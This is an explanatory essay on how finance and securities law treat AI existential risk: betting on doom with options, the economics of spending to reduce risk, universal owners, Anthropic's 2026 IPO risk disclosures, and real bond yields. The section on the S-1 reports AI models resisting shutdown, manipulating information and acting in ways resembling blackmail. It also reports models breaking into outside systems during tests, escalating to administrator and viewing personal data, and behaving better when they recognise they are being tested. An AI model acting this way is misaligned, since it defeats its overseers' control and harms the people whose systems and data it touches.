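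The risk of extinction doesn't change a selfish investor's choice between shares and bonds, but it makes both less attractive than spending the money now. Someone who will put off spending €100 only for an average of at least €110 in ten years would buy a bond with an average payout of €120, but not if the risk of extinction lowered that average to €108. If enough people reasoned like this, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that anyone who thinks markets have not priced in the arrival of powerful AI can therefore borrow cheaply today, or bet on a rise in real interest rates (rates after expected inflation).

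### The challenge to short the market

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who expect AI doom should bet on it much more directly by shorting shares, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he argued that signs of trouble would appear before the end, so anyone who expects a disaster could profit from them. Believers often answer that a deceptive AI will give no warning. Cowen replied that they are then predicting that years of further events and arguments will not persuade a single extra investor, which is odd if they find their own view convincing.

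The exchange resumed in August 2026, when Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* quoted the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to enrich the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. On that view, shorting is a terrible idea if AI enriches the economy, which is more likely, and pointless if it kills everyone. Cowen's answer was to stay invested and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "out-of-the-money puts". A put is a right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a fixed date. It is out of the money when that price is below the current one, so it pays only after a large fall. The buyer can't lose more than the price of the put.

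A hypothetical example shows how likely a crash must be for such a buyer to break even. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a put option, the right to sell it at 70 within a year, costs €0.50. An investor who spends €5,000 gets 10,000 puts. If the index falls to 40, each pays €30, for a total of €300,000. The purchase breaks even on average if a crash that deep has a one-in-60 chance each year. If wars and banking crises already account for a one-in-100 chance, AI has to add only a one-in-150 chance. An investor who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% a year would then break even on average if two-thirds of those catastrophes began with such a crash, early enough for the investor to collect. At 5% a year, the share needed is 13%.

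Cowen's advice makes sense for a person who assigns a high probability to doom and expects things to go wrong gradually. Puts would also pay out in AI disasters that never come near extinction. Real puts may cost more than assumed here, and the dispute is then mostly about how much warning there will be.

The replies about timing are stronger against short selling than against puts. Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* notes that a short seller can be ruined while waiting for the market to agree. If someone shorts the index at 100 and an AI boom raises it to 250, they have lost 150, and the broker will demand more collateral long before the crash. A buyer of puts loses a known sum each year and can buy new ones at the new price. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen adds that nobody needs a ten-year contract, and that if the world ends suddenly,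 someone who bought the puts with savings will not have lived any worse.

Collecting the winnings is a more serious difficulty. Strange Loop Canon was sympathetic to the challenge at first, but concluded that people who can't predict how or when the catastrophe will unfold have almost nothing to bet on. A rich person could ask a bank to write a special contract, at a high price. The essay also calls the belief in a catastrophe without warning unfalsifiable. That is a fair scientific criticism of the belief, but a put option that never pays out is still a bad purchase.

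Cowen's point about persuasion also has a gap, because it depends on investors selling once they come to believe in doom. If they come to believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the arithmetic above gives them no reason to swap shares for bonds. They might save less, which could lower share prices, but that is a much weaker signal than a panic. The idea can therefore spread widely without a crash, so a calm market is poor evidence that nobody accepts it.

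In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia. They think AI will transform the world and might then destroy it, and only the transformation has an obvious effect on prices. For an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Cowen calls purchases like Nvidia easy bets, because shares usually earn a normal return even when the buyer's theory is wrong. Strange Loop Canon agrees that owning Nvidia is a bet on AI becoming big, not deadly.

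Cowen suspects that worried people don't buy puts because they really expect things to turn out fine. That may be true of some, but many people who believe they are at risk from earthquakes don't insure against them, and someone who expects sudden extinction has a good financial reason not to buy puts.

### What society would pay

An investor's reasons for ignoring extinction don't apply to society as a whole. For example, an AI company worth €500 billion might be able to cut the chance of extinction by one in a million by delaying a product, at a cost of €1 billion. The delay would protect €500,000 of the company's expected value. If the company has a million shareholders who each value their life at €2 million, their added personal safety is worth €2 million in total. At the same value per life, the added safety of everyone on Earth is worth €16 billion. The delay would therefore be well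 worth its cost to society, even though the company would lose almost €1 billion by it.

Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates what reducing the risk of extinction from AI is worth to the world in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million per life that American agencies use when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

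The full model treats the danger as a single event ten years from now, with a 1% chance of killing everyone if nobody spends anything on prevention. Jones assumes that half of this risk cannot be removed, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The remaining life of a typical 40-year-old American is worth about 180 times today's average annual consumption, or about 120 times after allowing for the ten-year wait. People would therefore pay at most 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60% of one year's GDP, to remove the avoidable half of the risk.

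They should pay less than that each year, because spending removes only part of the risk. Jones's rough formula subtracts 20 percentage points for this and gives 40% of GDP a year, which is too high for the formula's approximations to hold. The exact solution takes into account that each further dollar removes less risk and is a greater sacrifice for people who are already cutting back. It gives 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $13,000 annually per American, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

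These figures are for people who care only about themselves. If they also value one future generation as large as the present one, the right amount to spend rises to 29.5% of GDP. If the initial risk is 0.1%, the right amount is zero. Jones ran the model ten million times with the main assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The average was 8.1% of GDP. The result was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% in 65% of them. For the United States, 1% would be nearly $300 billion a year.

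The model's weak point is how effective the spending would be. Nobody knows what share of the risk a year's GDP would remove, and there is no established figure to look up, as there is for the value of a life. The model therefore makes a better case that the answer could easily be above 1% than that it is 15.8%. It also explains why no investor will volunteer the money. Paying the $13,000 is worthwhile only if everyone else pays too, because one person's payment would reduce the risk by far too little to notice. Jones says that the actions of AI laboratories have "huge externalities", meaning harms to outsiders, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

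Jones takes the arrival of AI for granted. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether to build transformative AI at all, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In their account, doom requires that such AI arrives, that it takes over the important decisions, and that its goals are either wrong from the start or right at first but impossible to correct later. With a 50% chance at each step, the probability of doom is about 19%, of which 12.5 percentage points come from goals that are wrong from the start and 6.25 from goals that can't be corrected later. They treat such figures as illustrations and don't try to forecast.

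The model assumes a benevolent planner who chooses for all of humanity. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without the AI takeover and by 30% a year with it, unless the AI kills everyone at once. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The extinction risk the planner accepts depends almost entirely on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption stops adding to welfare.

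| Risk aversion | Highest chance of immediate extinction the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Above a value of 1, welfare has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth justifies only a small risk to everyone's life. At 1 or below, there is no limit, and enough wealth can justify almost any risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which is in line with most estimates from people's ordinary behaviour. But those estimates come from choices about money, and as the two economists acknowledge, it isn't obvious that they show how humanity should feel about extinction. The result ranges from 0.28% to 45% across plausible values, so it can't settle the matter alone.

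They also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the danger if nobody could stop the technology. Even with risk aversion at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because, when consumption grows by 30% a year, a cut to one-eighth sets people back only about seven years. After that, they are richer than today. The figure for much smaller dangers may be more telling. With a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance of extinction after fifty years, the planner would still give up a quarter of consumption.

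No such planner exists, and Growiec and Prettner observe that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision instead. They add that these people's careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. Such leaders would be near the top of the table, and they would be deciding for people near the bottom.

### Whether owning everything changes the sum

A universal owner might seem like finance's closest equivalent to that planner, since it holds a stake in nearly everything. Kemp and colleagues argue that such a fund should use its power to stop any company that endangers its other holdings.

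Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company in a world market worth €100 trillion. One of them, an AI company worth €1 trillion, could add 10% to its value by releasing a model early, but this would carry a 1% chance of a disaster that cuts the value of all shares by a fifth. The fund would gain €1 billion from the release and lose an expected €2 billion across its portfolio, so it should object. An investor who owns only the AI company would gain 10% against an expected loss of 0.2%, so they should support the release.

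This is an improvement on the ordinary investor's position, but it falls well short of the planner's. At €2 million a life, the world's people are worth 160 times as much as all the shares in the example, and the fund counts only the shares. But if an early release made thousands of other companies more productive, the fund would collect part of those gains too, and might reasonably want AI to go faster.

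Trustees often object that their fiduciary duty forbids them to act on wider concerns. Kemp and colleagues answer that funds have avoided tobacco, arms and gambling for years without losing much diversification. They cite a study by the investor Jeremy Grantham, which found that leaving out any one of nine major sectors made no significant difference to American share returns over three decades. A thirty-year average doesn't much help a trustee who sells AI shares during a boom and has to explain the next annual report. But the universal owner's argument doesn't require selling. A fund that objects to a release because it would cost its members €1 billion net is pursuing returns in the ordinary sense.

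Kemp and colleagues also argue that universities, churches and sovereign funds that mean to last forever shouldn't help to endanger civilisation, because they can't outlive it. They admit that good intentions don't guarantee anything. Norway's oil fund, for example, promises to protect wealth for future generations, but most of the money paid into it comes from oil and gas.

Limited influence is a bigger problem for investors than duty. The chapter finds that past campaigns to sell listed shares did little financial damage to tobacco or arms makers, though they helped to make regulation acceptable. Investors have most power when a company needs new money, in private funding rounds and at its first public share sale. Frontier AI companies have needed a lot of new money, so large funds had a better chance of influencing them in 2026 than they have with an established oil company. However, Kemp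 and colleagues rate investors' leverage over advanced AI as only "medium", and founders often keep voting control, which limits what shareholder resolutions can do.

Free-riding is less of an obstacle than it looks. The fund in the example receives only 1% of the benefit of stopping the release, but that share is worth €1 billion. A €10 million campaign would be worth running if it raised the chance of success by just over one percentage point.

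Competition weakens the case for stopping the company even more. If there is an 80% chance that a private or foreign rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, stopping the first company avoids only a fifth of the expected harm. The fund then saves €400 million but gives up €1 billion, so it should leave the company alone. Growiec and Prettner make the same point about countries, arguing that an agreement among American companies to hold back would fail if China and others did not join it.

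A universal owner that follows its own reasoning therefore asks governments for rules that bind every competitor. Investors have already done this on climate. In 2018, 420 of them, managing more than $32 trillion, called for stricter emissions rules. Kemp and colleagues think such appeals work only if the industry is politically weak enough to regulate, or if the investors are strong enough to overcome its resistance.

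## How companies disclose catastrophic risk in securities filings

Investors who want to judge the dangers of AI for themselves need facts that only the AI companies have, such as how a model behaved in tests and what has already gone wrong. US law requires a company to disclose some of these facts when it first sells shares to the public. The company files a registration statement on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The S-1 includes a prospectus for buyers, whose "risk factors" describe what could make the investment lose value. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and warned buyers in it that AI might threaten humanity. How much investors can infer from that warning depends partly on why companies write risk factors.

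### What the law asks for

An SEC rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires companies to disclose the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". A company must explain how each factor affects it and put risks that any company faces at the end, under a separate heading. If the section runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages. The rule covers risks to the investment, so a company need not mention a danger to humanity unless it is also material to investors, and it is unclear whether such a danger meets the test for materiality.

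Lawyers tend to include such a danger anyway, because of Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It lets buyers sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed so as not to be misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the officers who signed and the banks that underwrote the sale are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

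Damages per share are roughly the offer price minus the share's later value, though defendants can subtract any part of the fall that had another cause. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83. If the price fell to $50 because of something the company should have disclosed, and every original buyer sued, the claims could total about $32 billion.

In 1995 Congress gave companies a "safe harbor" for forecasts, but excluded initial public offerings. A company listing for the first time therefore relies on "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine that judges developed, which holds that a hopeful forecast doesn't mislead investors if specific warnings on the same subject accompany it. A promise that AI will cure diseases is thus legally safer with a warning nearby that AI might cause a disaster. The warning takes only a few lines, and omitting it might cost the company billions.

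A risk warning doesn't protect a company that presents a past event as a mere possibility. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because it had kept referring them to a general warning about security failures after finding a flaw that exposed users' data. An AI company whose models have already broken into someone's computers would therefore have a weak defense if it wrote only that they could do so.

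A warning can protect a company from its shareholders, but other people who are injured can use it in court as evidence that the company knew of the risk. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the risk of losing control of AI. According to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the groups quoted leading figures at all five companies acknowledging severe threats.

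Section 11 also requires buyers to sue within three years of the offering, so someone who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 can't use it to sue over an omission that comes to light in 2030. The company has to update its risk factors in later annual reports, but investors who sue over those reports generally have to prove that it misled them knowingly or recklessly.

### The usual wording before Anthropic

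For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues analysed more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies filed with the SEC in five years. The share of companies that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, and they were paying more attention to cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI. Many passages were generic or gave no details of how the company was addressing the risk.

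The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of the large companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common risk was harm to reputation, which 38% mentioned, while 20% mentioned cybersecurity. Loss of control was not among the leading categories in either study. This is unsurprising because most of these companies buy AI rather than build it. A bank, for example, has more reason to warn about a chatbot that gives bad advice than to discuss superintelligence.

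In February 2026, when three large AI companies were reportedly racing to go public, Ervine, who writes for a securities-law blog, asked in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (2026) whether "our AI might destroy humanity" would appear in their prospectuses. Ervine spent five minutes searching the SEC's database and found much milder wording. One company wrote that AI with an impact on human rights, privacy or employment might bring it "reputational harm". Another also listed claims, lawsuits and closer attention from regulators. Ervine half-jokingly paraphrased the risk as customers or investors coming to think the company's AI could destroy humanity, which would make the shares fall.

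Ervine could see why a lawyer would leave extinction out. Risk factors exist to describe risks to an investment and protect the company from lawsuits, and after an extinction there would be no investments or lawsuits. But the heads of these companies had speculated publicly about extinction, so a prospectus that said AI could transform the world for the better, without adding that it could also cause human extinction, would look strange. This matters legally because Section 11 covers omissions that make the rest of the document misleading.

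### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 to the SEC. Reuters saw a version in late September. About 80 of the 261 pages in that version's main body dealt with risk, and 48 described the business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed in June, had given about 38 of 277 pages to risk. In Anthropic's published S-1, the risk section had grown to 93 of 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

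The length of Anthropic's risk factors section is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for the one in Meta's prospectus. But the quantum computer maker Quantinuum used 50,400, and few people expect quantum computers to cause deaths. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary commercial problems, such as computing contracts it can't cancel, dependence on a few large customers, and its dispute with the Pentagon.

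In its IPO filing, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised such systems or allowed them "to operate with a high degree of autonomy". It attributed the concern to people "within our organization" as well as to outside researchers, regulators and policymakers, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. SpaceX, by contrast, warned among other things that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot Grok could produce explicit images or misinformation and lead to enforcement actions.

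Anthropic's warning includes a condition about autonomy, but the company plans to build AI that would meet it. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that the same prospectus forecasts "Powerful AI" that outperforms top human experts in nearly every field and runs for weeks with little or no human intervention. A reader who believes that forecast should therefore expect the condition to be met.

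Anthropic told investors that models could show "self-preserving behaviors", including attempts to "resist shutdown", to hide or manipulate information, and to do something "resembling blackmail" so that people would keep them running. International Business Times UK treats this as a concern about future systems only. Mills reports that Anthropic said AI models, including its own, had already behaved in ways resembling blackmail. At least some evidence supports Mills's account. Ervine recalls that Anthropic itself published a simulation in 2025 in which an AI system blackmailed a company manager. The manager was invented, so the test shows that a model can produce the behaviour but is much weaker evidence of how often one would do so in a real office.

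Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained access to outside companies' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. After the Alphabet ruling, a prospectus that omitted these incidents would have been hard to defend legally.

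Anthropic also warned that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The company called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they follow their makers' intentions "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The disclosure probably also has a legal purpose. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that calls its models safe because they passed its tests should therefore disclose that the models may have known they were being tested.

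The filing also warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic's models already write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including its safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or pass flaws on to its successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company told investors such flaws might be "difficult to detect or remediate". Development might also outpace the company's ability to evaluate new models.

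Anthropic amended its S-1 before the listing. According to thezvi in *AI #193*, the new version said the company "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Most risk factors could stay the same for years, but this one describes a threshold that Anthropic thought it might be about to cross.

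### How harm to humanity becomes harm to shareholders

A risk factor has to explain a danger to the investment, so for most of its warnings, Anthropic described how the problem could hurt the company. The steps leading to that harm depend on what goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | What happens next | Cost to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve faster than safety measures | Accidents, intervention by regulators, damage to reputation | Harm to the business |
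| Another company's model causes a serious accident | A backlash against the whole industry and sweeping new rules | Harm to the business even though Anthropic did nothing wrong |
| A model turns out after release to have an unexpected ability | Anthropic withdraws, retrains or modifies it | The expense of doing so |
| An AI agent injures someone or damages property | The customer sues, perhaps even after setting up the agent itself | Legal claims, which insurance may not cover |
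| The public comes to believe that AI systems have feelings | Campaigns and new rules about how companies may treat them | Limits on operations |

The row about unexpected abilities draws on a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The passage lists "safety incidents" and the need to change models "at significant expense" as possible results. Analysts also describe such risks to their clients as business consequences. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says the failure of an AI agent could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among corporate customers. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior"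 meant for a company's ability to grow.

Measuring a catastrophe by what shareholders lose can leave out most of the harm. Suppose an AI company's model helps an attacker poison a city's water, and 5,000 people die. Their families win €2 million for each death, or €10 billion in total. Customers who leave take €3 billion a year in sales with them, and withdrawing and retraining the model costs €1 billion. Shareholders lose €14 billion in the first year. If a law had capped the company's liability at €1 billion, they would lose only €5 billion, though the same number of people would have died. If the model killed everyone, none of these losses would arise, because there would be no families to sue, no customers to leave and no regulator to order a withdrawal.

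The warning about existential risk therefore differs from the other risk factors, which describe how shareholders could lose money in events that the rest of society would survive. Reading that AI might end humanity doesn't help a buyer compare Anthropic's shares with other investments. The warning mainly serves to balance the promises elsewhere in the document and to show the public what the company is willing to say officially.

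### Boilerplate, advertising or understatement

Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik, in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), considers the S-1 extraordinary in degree but otherwise typical of such filings. Anthropic says it tries to reduce the danger, "but there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", and lawyers write nearly the same sentence about new factories. In September, Semafor had published a parody in which a company offers "no guarantee" that its products won't cause civilisation to collapse, and the wording of the real filing was fairly close. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

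This criticism is right about the form and about many of the 93 pages, but it applies much less to the disclosures about break-ins, evaluation awareness and accelerating research. Unlike a sentence about "no assurance", a description of a company's own model taking over an administrator's account couldn't be copied from another prospectus.

Others regard the warnings as advertising. The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* describes the S-1 as the nearest thing to a written creed for the beliefs behind the AI boom, and criticizes Anthropic for inflating its product by giving it human qualities. In Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the AI companies' calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the listings and could help build "a wall or a moat" against smaller rivals.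 He was talking about the companies' public statements in general, not the risk factors specifically.

Advertising may explain some of these disclosures, because a warning that a product might end the world also suggests that the product is powerful, and Anthropic sells itself to businesses as the careful supplier. Its founders wrote in their letter to shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". But advertising doesn't explain the admissions that would displease a customer looking for a careful supplier. According to Business Standard, Anthropic said in the September draft that the returns on safety spending were unclear. Mills reports that Anthropic also told buyers that competition might push its models ahead of its safety measures.

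Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", treats most problems with its models' behaviour as ordinary, plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. Meanwhile, in his view, its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't pursue this.

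Anthropic's statements elsewhere support Mowshowitz. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, whereas the S-1 used the word "could". In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. The comparable passage in the S-1 says that systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of "humans losing control over AI systems". The S-1 passages on this subject that the press quoted were mostly about hard-to-detect flaws and harm to the business.

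A securities lawyer could answer that Amodei's 10–25% is one person's guess, and that a company that put it in a registration statement would have to defend it in court as an opinion with a reasonable basis. A warning that something "could" happen is true whether the probability is 0.1% or 25%. This is a good defence against the charge of dishonesty, but a lawyer who makes it concedes much of what Mowshowitz says, because investors learn almost nothing from such a warning about how likely the event is.

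Of the three complaints, the one about understatement has the best evidence, since anyone can compare what the company said in two places. The company could also partly address it without guessing at probabilities. For example, the September draft gave no figure for safety spending, but Anthropic had said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Publishing a figure like that every year would help investors and outsiders judge how seriously the company takes its own warnings.

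David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability might outpace safety. He called this a governance issue, not an ordinary technology risk. Disclosure is an odd remedy for such a problem. It lets investors decide not to buy shares or, once they own them, press for changes. But Anthropic's founders keep a majority of the votes, so investors who took the warning seriously could really only decide not to buy.

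### The November listing

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics led by the Center for AI Safety released the MisAnthropic Statement, which accused the company of racing towards superintelligence while weakening its safety commitments. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. On 19 November Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%.

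OpenAI had also filed confidentially in June, but Altman said in September that it would not list in 2026, citing safety. He called even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic's investors had read similar figures from its own staff before they bought.

A buyer who believes AI could cause extinction can still prefer the shares because, as Mowshowitz remarks about Anthropic's own bonds, the stock and the bond perform identically if AI kills everyone. Choosing the shares therefore doesn't show that buyers thought the risk was small.

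Demand for shares doesn't reveal much about smaller disasters either, because a share's price depends on both the chance of a disaster and what the share would be worth without one. Suppose an AI accident would make Anthropic's shares worthless but leave the rest of the economy intact. Ignoring interest and any reward for taking risk, a buyer who puts the chance of that at 1% and thinks the shares would otherwise be worth about $84 will pay $83, and so will a buyer who puts it at 30% and thinks they would otherwise be worth about $119. The buyer who sees more danger may well also expect more from the technology, since a more capable AI could both earn more and do more damage.

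The buyers also weren't a cross-section of investors. Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company, so it needed just enough people who liked the shares at $83. Investors put off by the risk factors didn't order any, and betting against newly listed shares is hard because there are few to borrow. The first-day rise is even weaker evidence of how investors judged the risks. Banks usually price a new issue a little low so that it sells, and Anthropic's 17% rise was close to the average for American listings since 1980, which is almost a fifth by Ritter's figures.

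The valuation was about a quarter below the $2 trillion that Reuters had reported as possible in September. Between then and the listing, the public learned of 93 pages of risks, hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments, and a third quarter in which, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic fell behind OpenAI in growth. The share price alone can't show which of these disclosures concerned investors.

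## What bond and share prices reveal about expectations

An AI company's share price reflects both the danger of AI and the profits buyers hope for. Economists who want to know how investors expect AI to affect the world therefore often look at government bonds, whose payments don't depend on which company succeeds. Inflation-linked bonds, called TIPS in the United States, are the most useful because their payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield, the yearly return to someone who holds the bond until it matures, directly measures the real interest rate. In standard economic theory, real rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

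### Why riches and extinction should both raise rates

Suppose someone can either spend €100 today or lend it for a year. Most people would rather have money now than later, so they want some interest just for waiting. Economists call this impatience ρ (rho), and 1% a year is a common assumption. If the lender also expects to be richer next year, an extra euro will matter less then. The growth rate of their spending is g, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra euro loses value as a person gets richer. When γ is 1, someone whose spending grows by 2% values an extra euro about 2% less. When γ is 2, they value it about 4% less. The lender may also be dead by the time the money comes back, and δ (delta) is the yearly probability of extinction. To make lending worthwhile, the real interest rate r has to cover all of this:

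r = ρ + γg + δ

At a lower rate, people would save less and borrow more until the rate rose. The exact condition is 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 − δ), and taking logarithms gives the sum as an approximation when the numbers are small.

With γ at 1, three cases look like this.

| Case | Impatience (ρ) | Growth (γg) | Extinction (δ) | Real interest rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth of 2% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
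| The same growth with a 1% yearly chance of extinction | 1% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Growth of 30% | 1% | 30% | 0% | 31% |

Growth of 30% a year would be unmistakable in bond yields, but extinction risk is much harder to detect. A 1% yearly chance of extinction, roughly Hinton's estimate, would raise yields only as much as an increase in growth from 2% to 3%.

The table also assumes that people are certain about growth, but real investors would see only some chance of a transformation. Suppose a bond that pays €100 in thirty years sells for €41, a real yield of 3%. Investors then come to believe there is a 10% chance that, before it pays, AI will have killed everyone or made everyone so rich that €100 means nothing to them. They will pay about 10% less for the bond, raising its yield only to 3.4%. At a 50% chance, the price halves and the yield reaches 5.4%. Ten-year bonds are a better test of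 forecasts that AI will have these effects soon, because a 50% chance within ten years would push a 3% yield above 10%. Yields can therefore be evidence against confident predictions that AI will soon transform or end the world, but they can hardly rule out a 10% chance.

### What yields implied in 2023

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared this theory with actual yields. The American thirty-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a loss after inflation. The economists concluded that investors did not see a high probability of either explosive growth or extinction in the next thirty to fifty years, and they thought yields were especially strong evidence against transformative AI arriving within ten years.

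This inference holds only if real interest rates rise with expected growth, and several earlier studies had found a weak or negative link. Those studies mostly had to estimate expected inflation from past data. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. By a rough extrapolation, the American ten-year yield at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade. Their data go back only to 1985 in Britain and 1999 in the United States, and the twenty-year periods overlap heavily, so the data contain few independent observations.

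The longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), adds professional forecasters' inflation expectations for 89 countries over thirty years. It also finds that real rates rise when forecasters raise their growth forecasts. This is good evidence that rates respond to growth of a few per cent, but nobody has data on growth of 30%, the paper's threshold for transformative AI that goes well.

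There are no comparable data for extinction either, so Chow and colleagues rely on how people behave when their own life expectancy changes. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies found that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, though the economists consider that evidence weak.

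Interest rates would rise even if people who expected extinction saved only a little less, for example if millions of them saved €4,500 a year instead of €5,000. Some might not cut back at all, because someone who thinks extinction is 50% likely still needs money to live on if it doesn't happen, and may sensibly plan only for that case. Institutions are a bigger problem for the theory. A pension fund buys long-term bonds to cover the pensions it has promised, and would probably keep buying them whatever its managers thought about extinction.

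Uncertainty also complicates the link because it can lower rates. Suppose AI has an even chance of doubling or halving a worker's income. On average, their income will rise by 25%. But with γ at 1, an extra euro is worth half as much to them if their income doubles and twice as much if it halves, so on average it is worth 25% more than today. The worker should therefore save more despite expecting to be richer. Chow and colleagues accept that investors give extra weight to futures in which money is scarce, but they don't think this overturns their argument. Their view is plausible if almost everyone expects to gain from AI, but much less plausible if many people fear for their jobs.

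Expecting a disaster that people would survive lowers bond yields, since people save more to protect themselves. Fear of extinction has the opposite effect, so if investors worried about both extinction and an AI accident on the scale of a pandemic, yields might hardly move.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can mean more of the same goods or entirely new ones. A tenth identical car is worth little to its owner, but people would save for a cure for ageing. If AI mainly brings new goods, an extra euro in the future may stay valuable even as people get much richer, so interest rates need not rise much.

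### What has pushed yields up since then

Real yields have risen a long way since the 2023 argument. According to the German investment article *US-Anleihen* (2026), the US ten-year real yield was 2.78% on 23 November 2026, and the thirty-year real yield was 3.19%, about twice its level at the end of 2022. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that four days earlier the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002. The ten-year real yield has been higher before, reaching 4.41% in January 2000, near the height of the dot-com boom.

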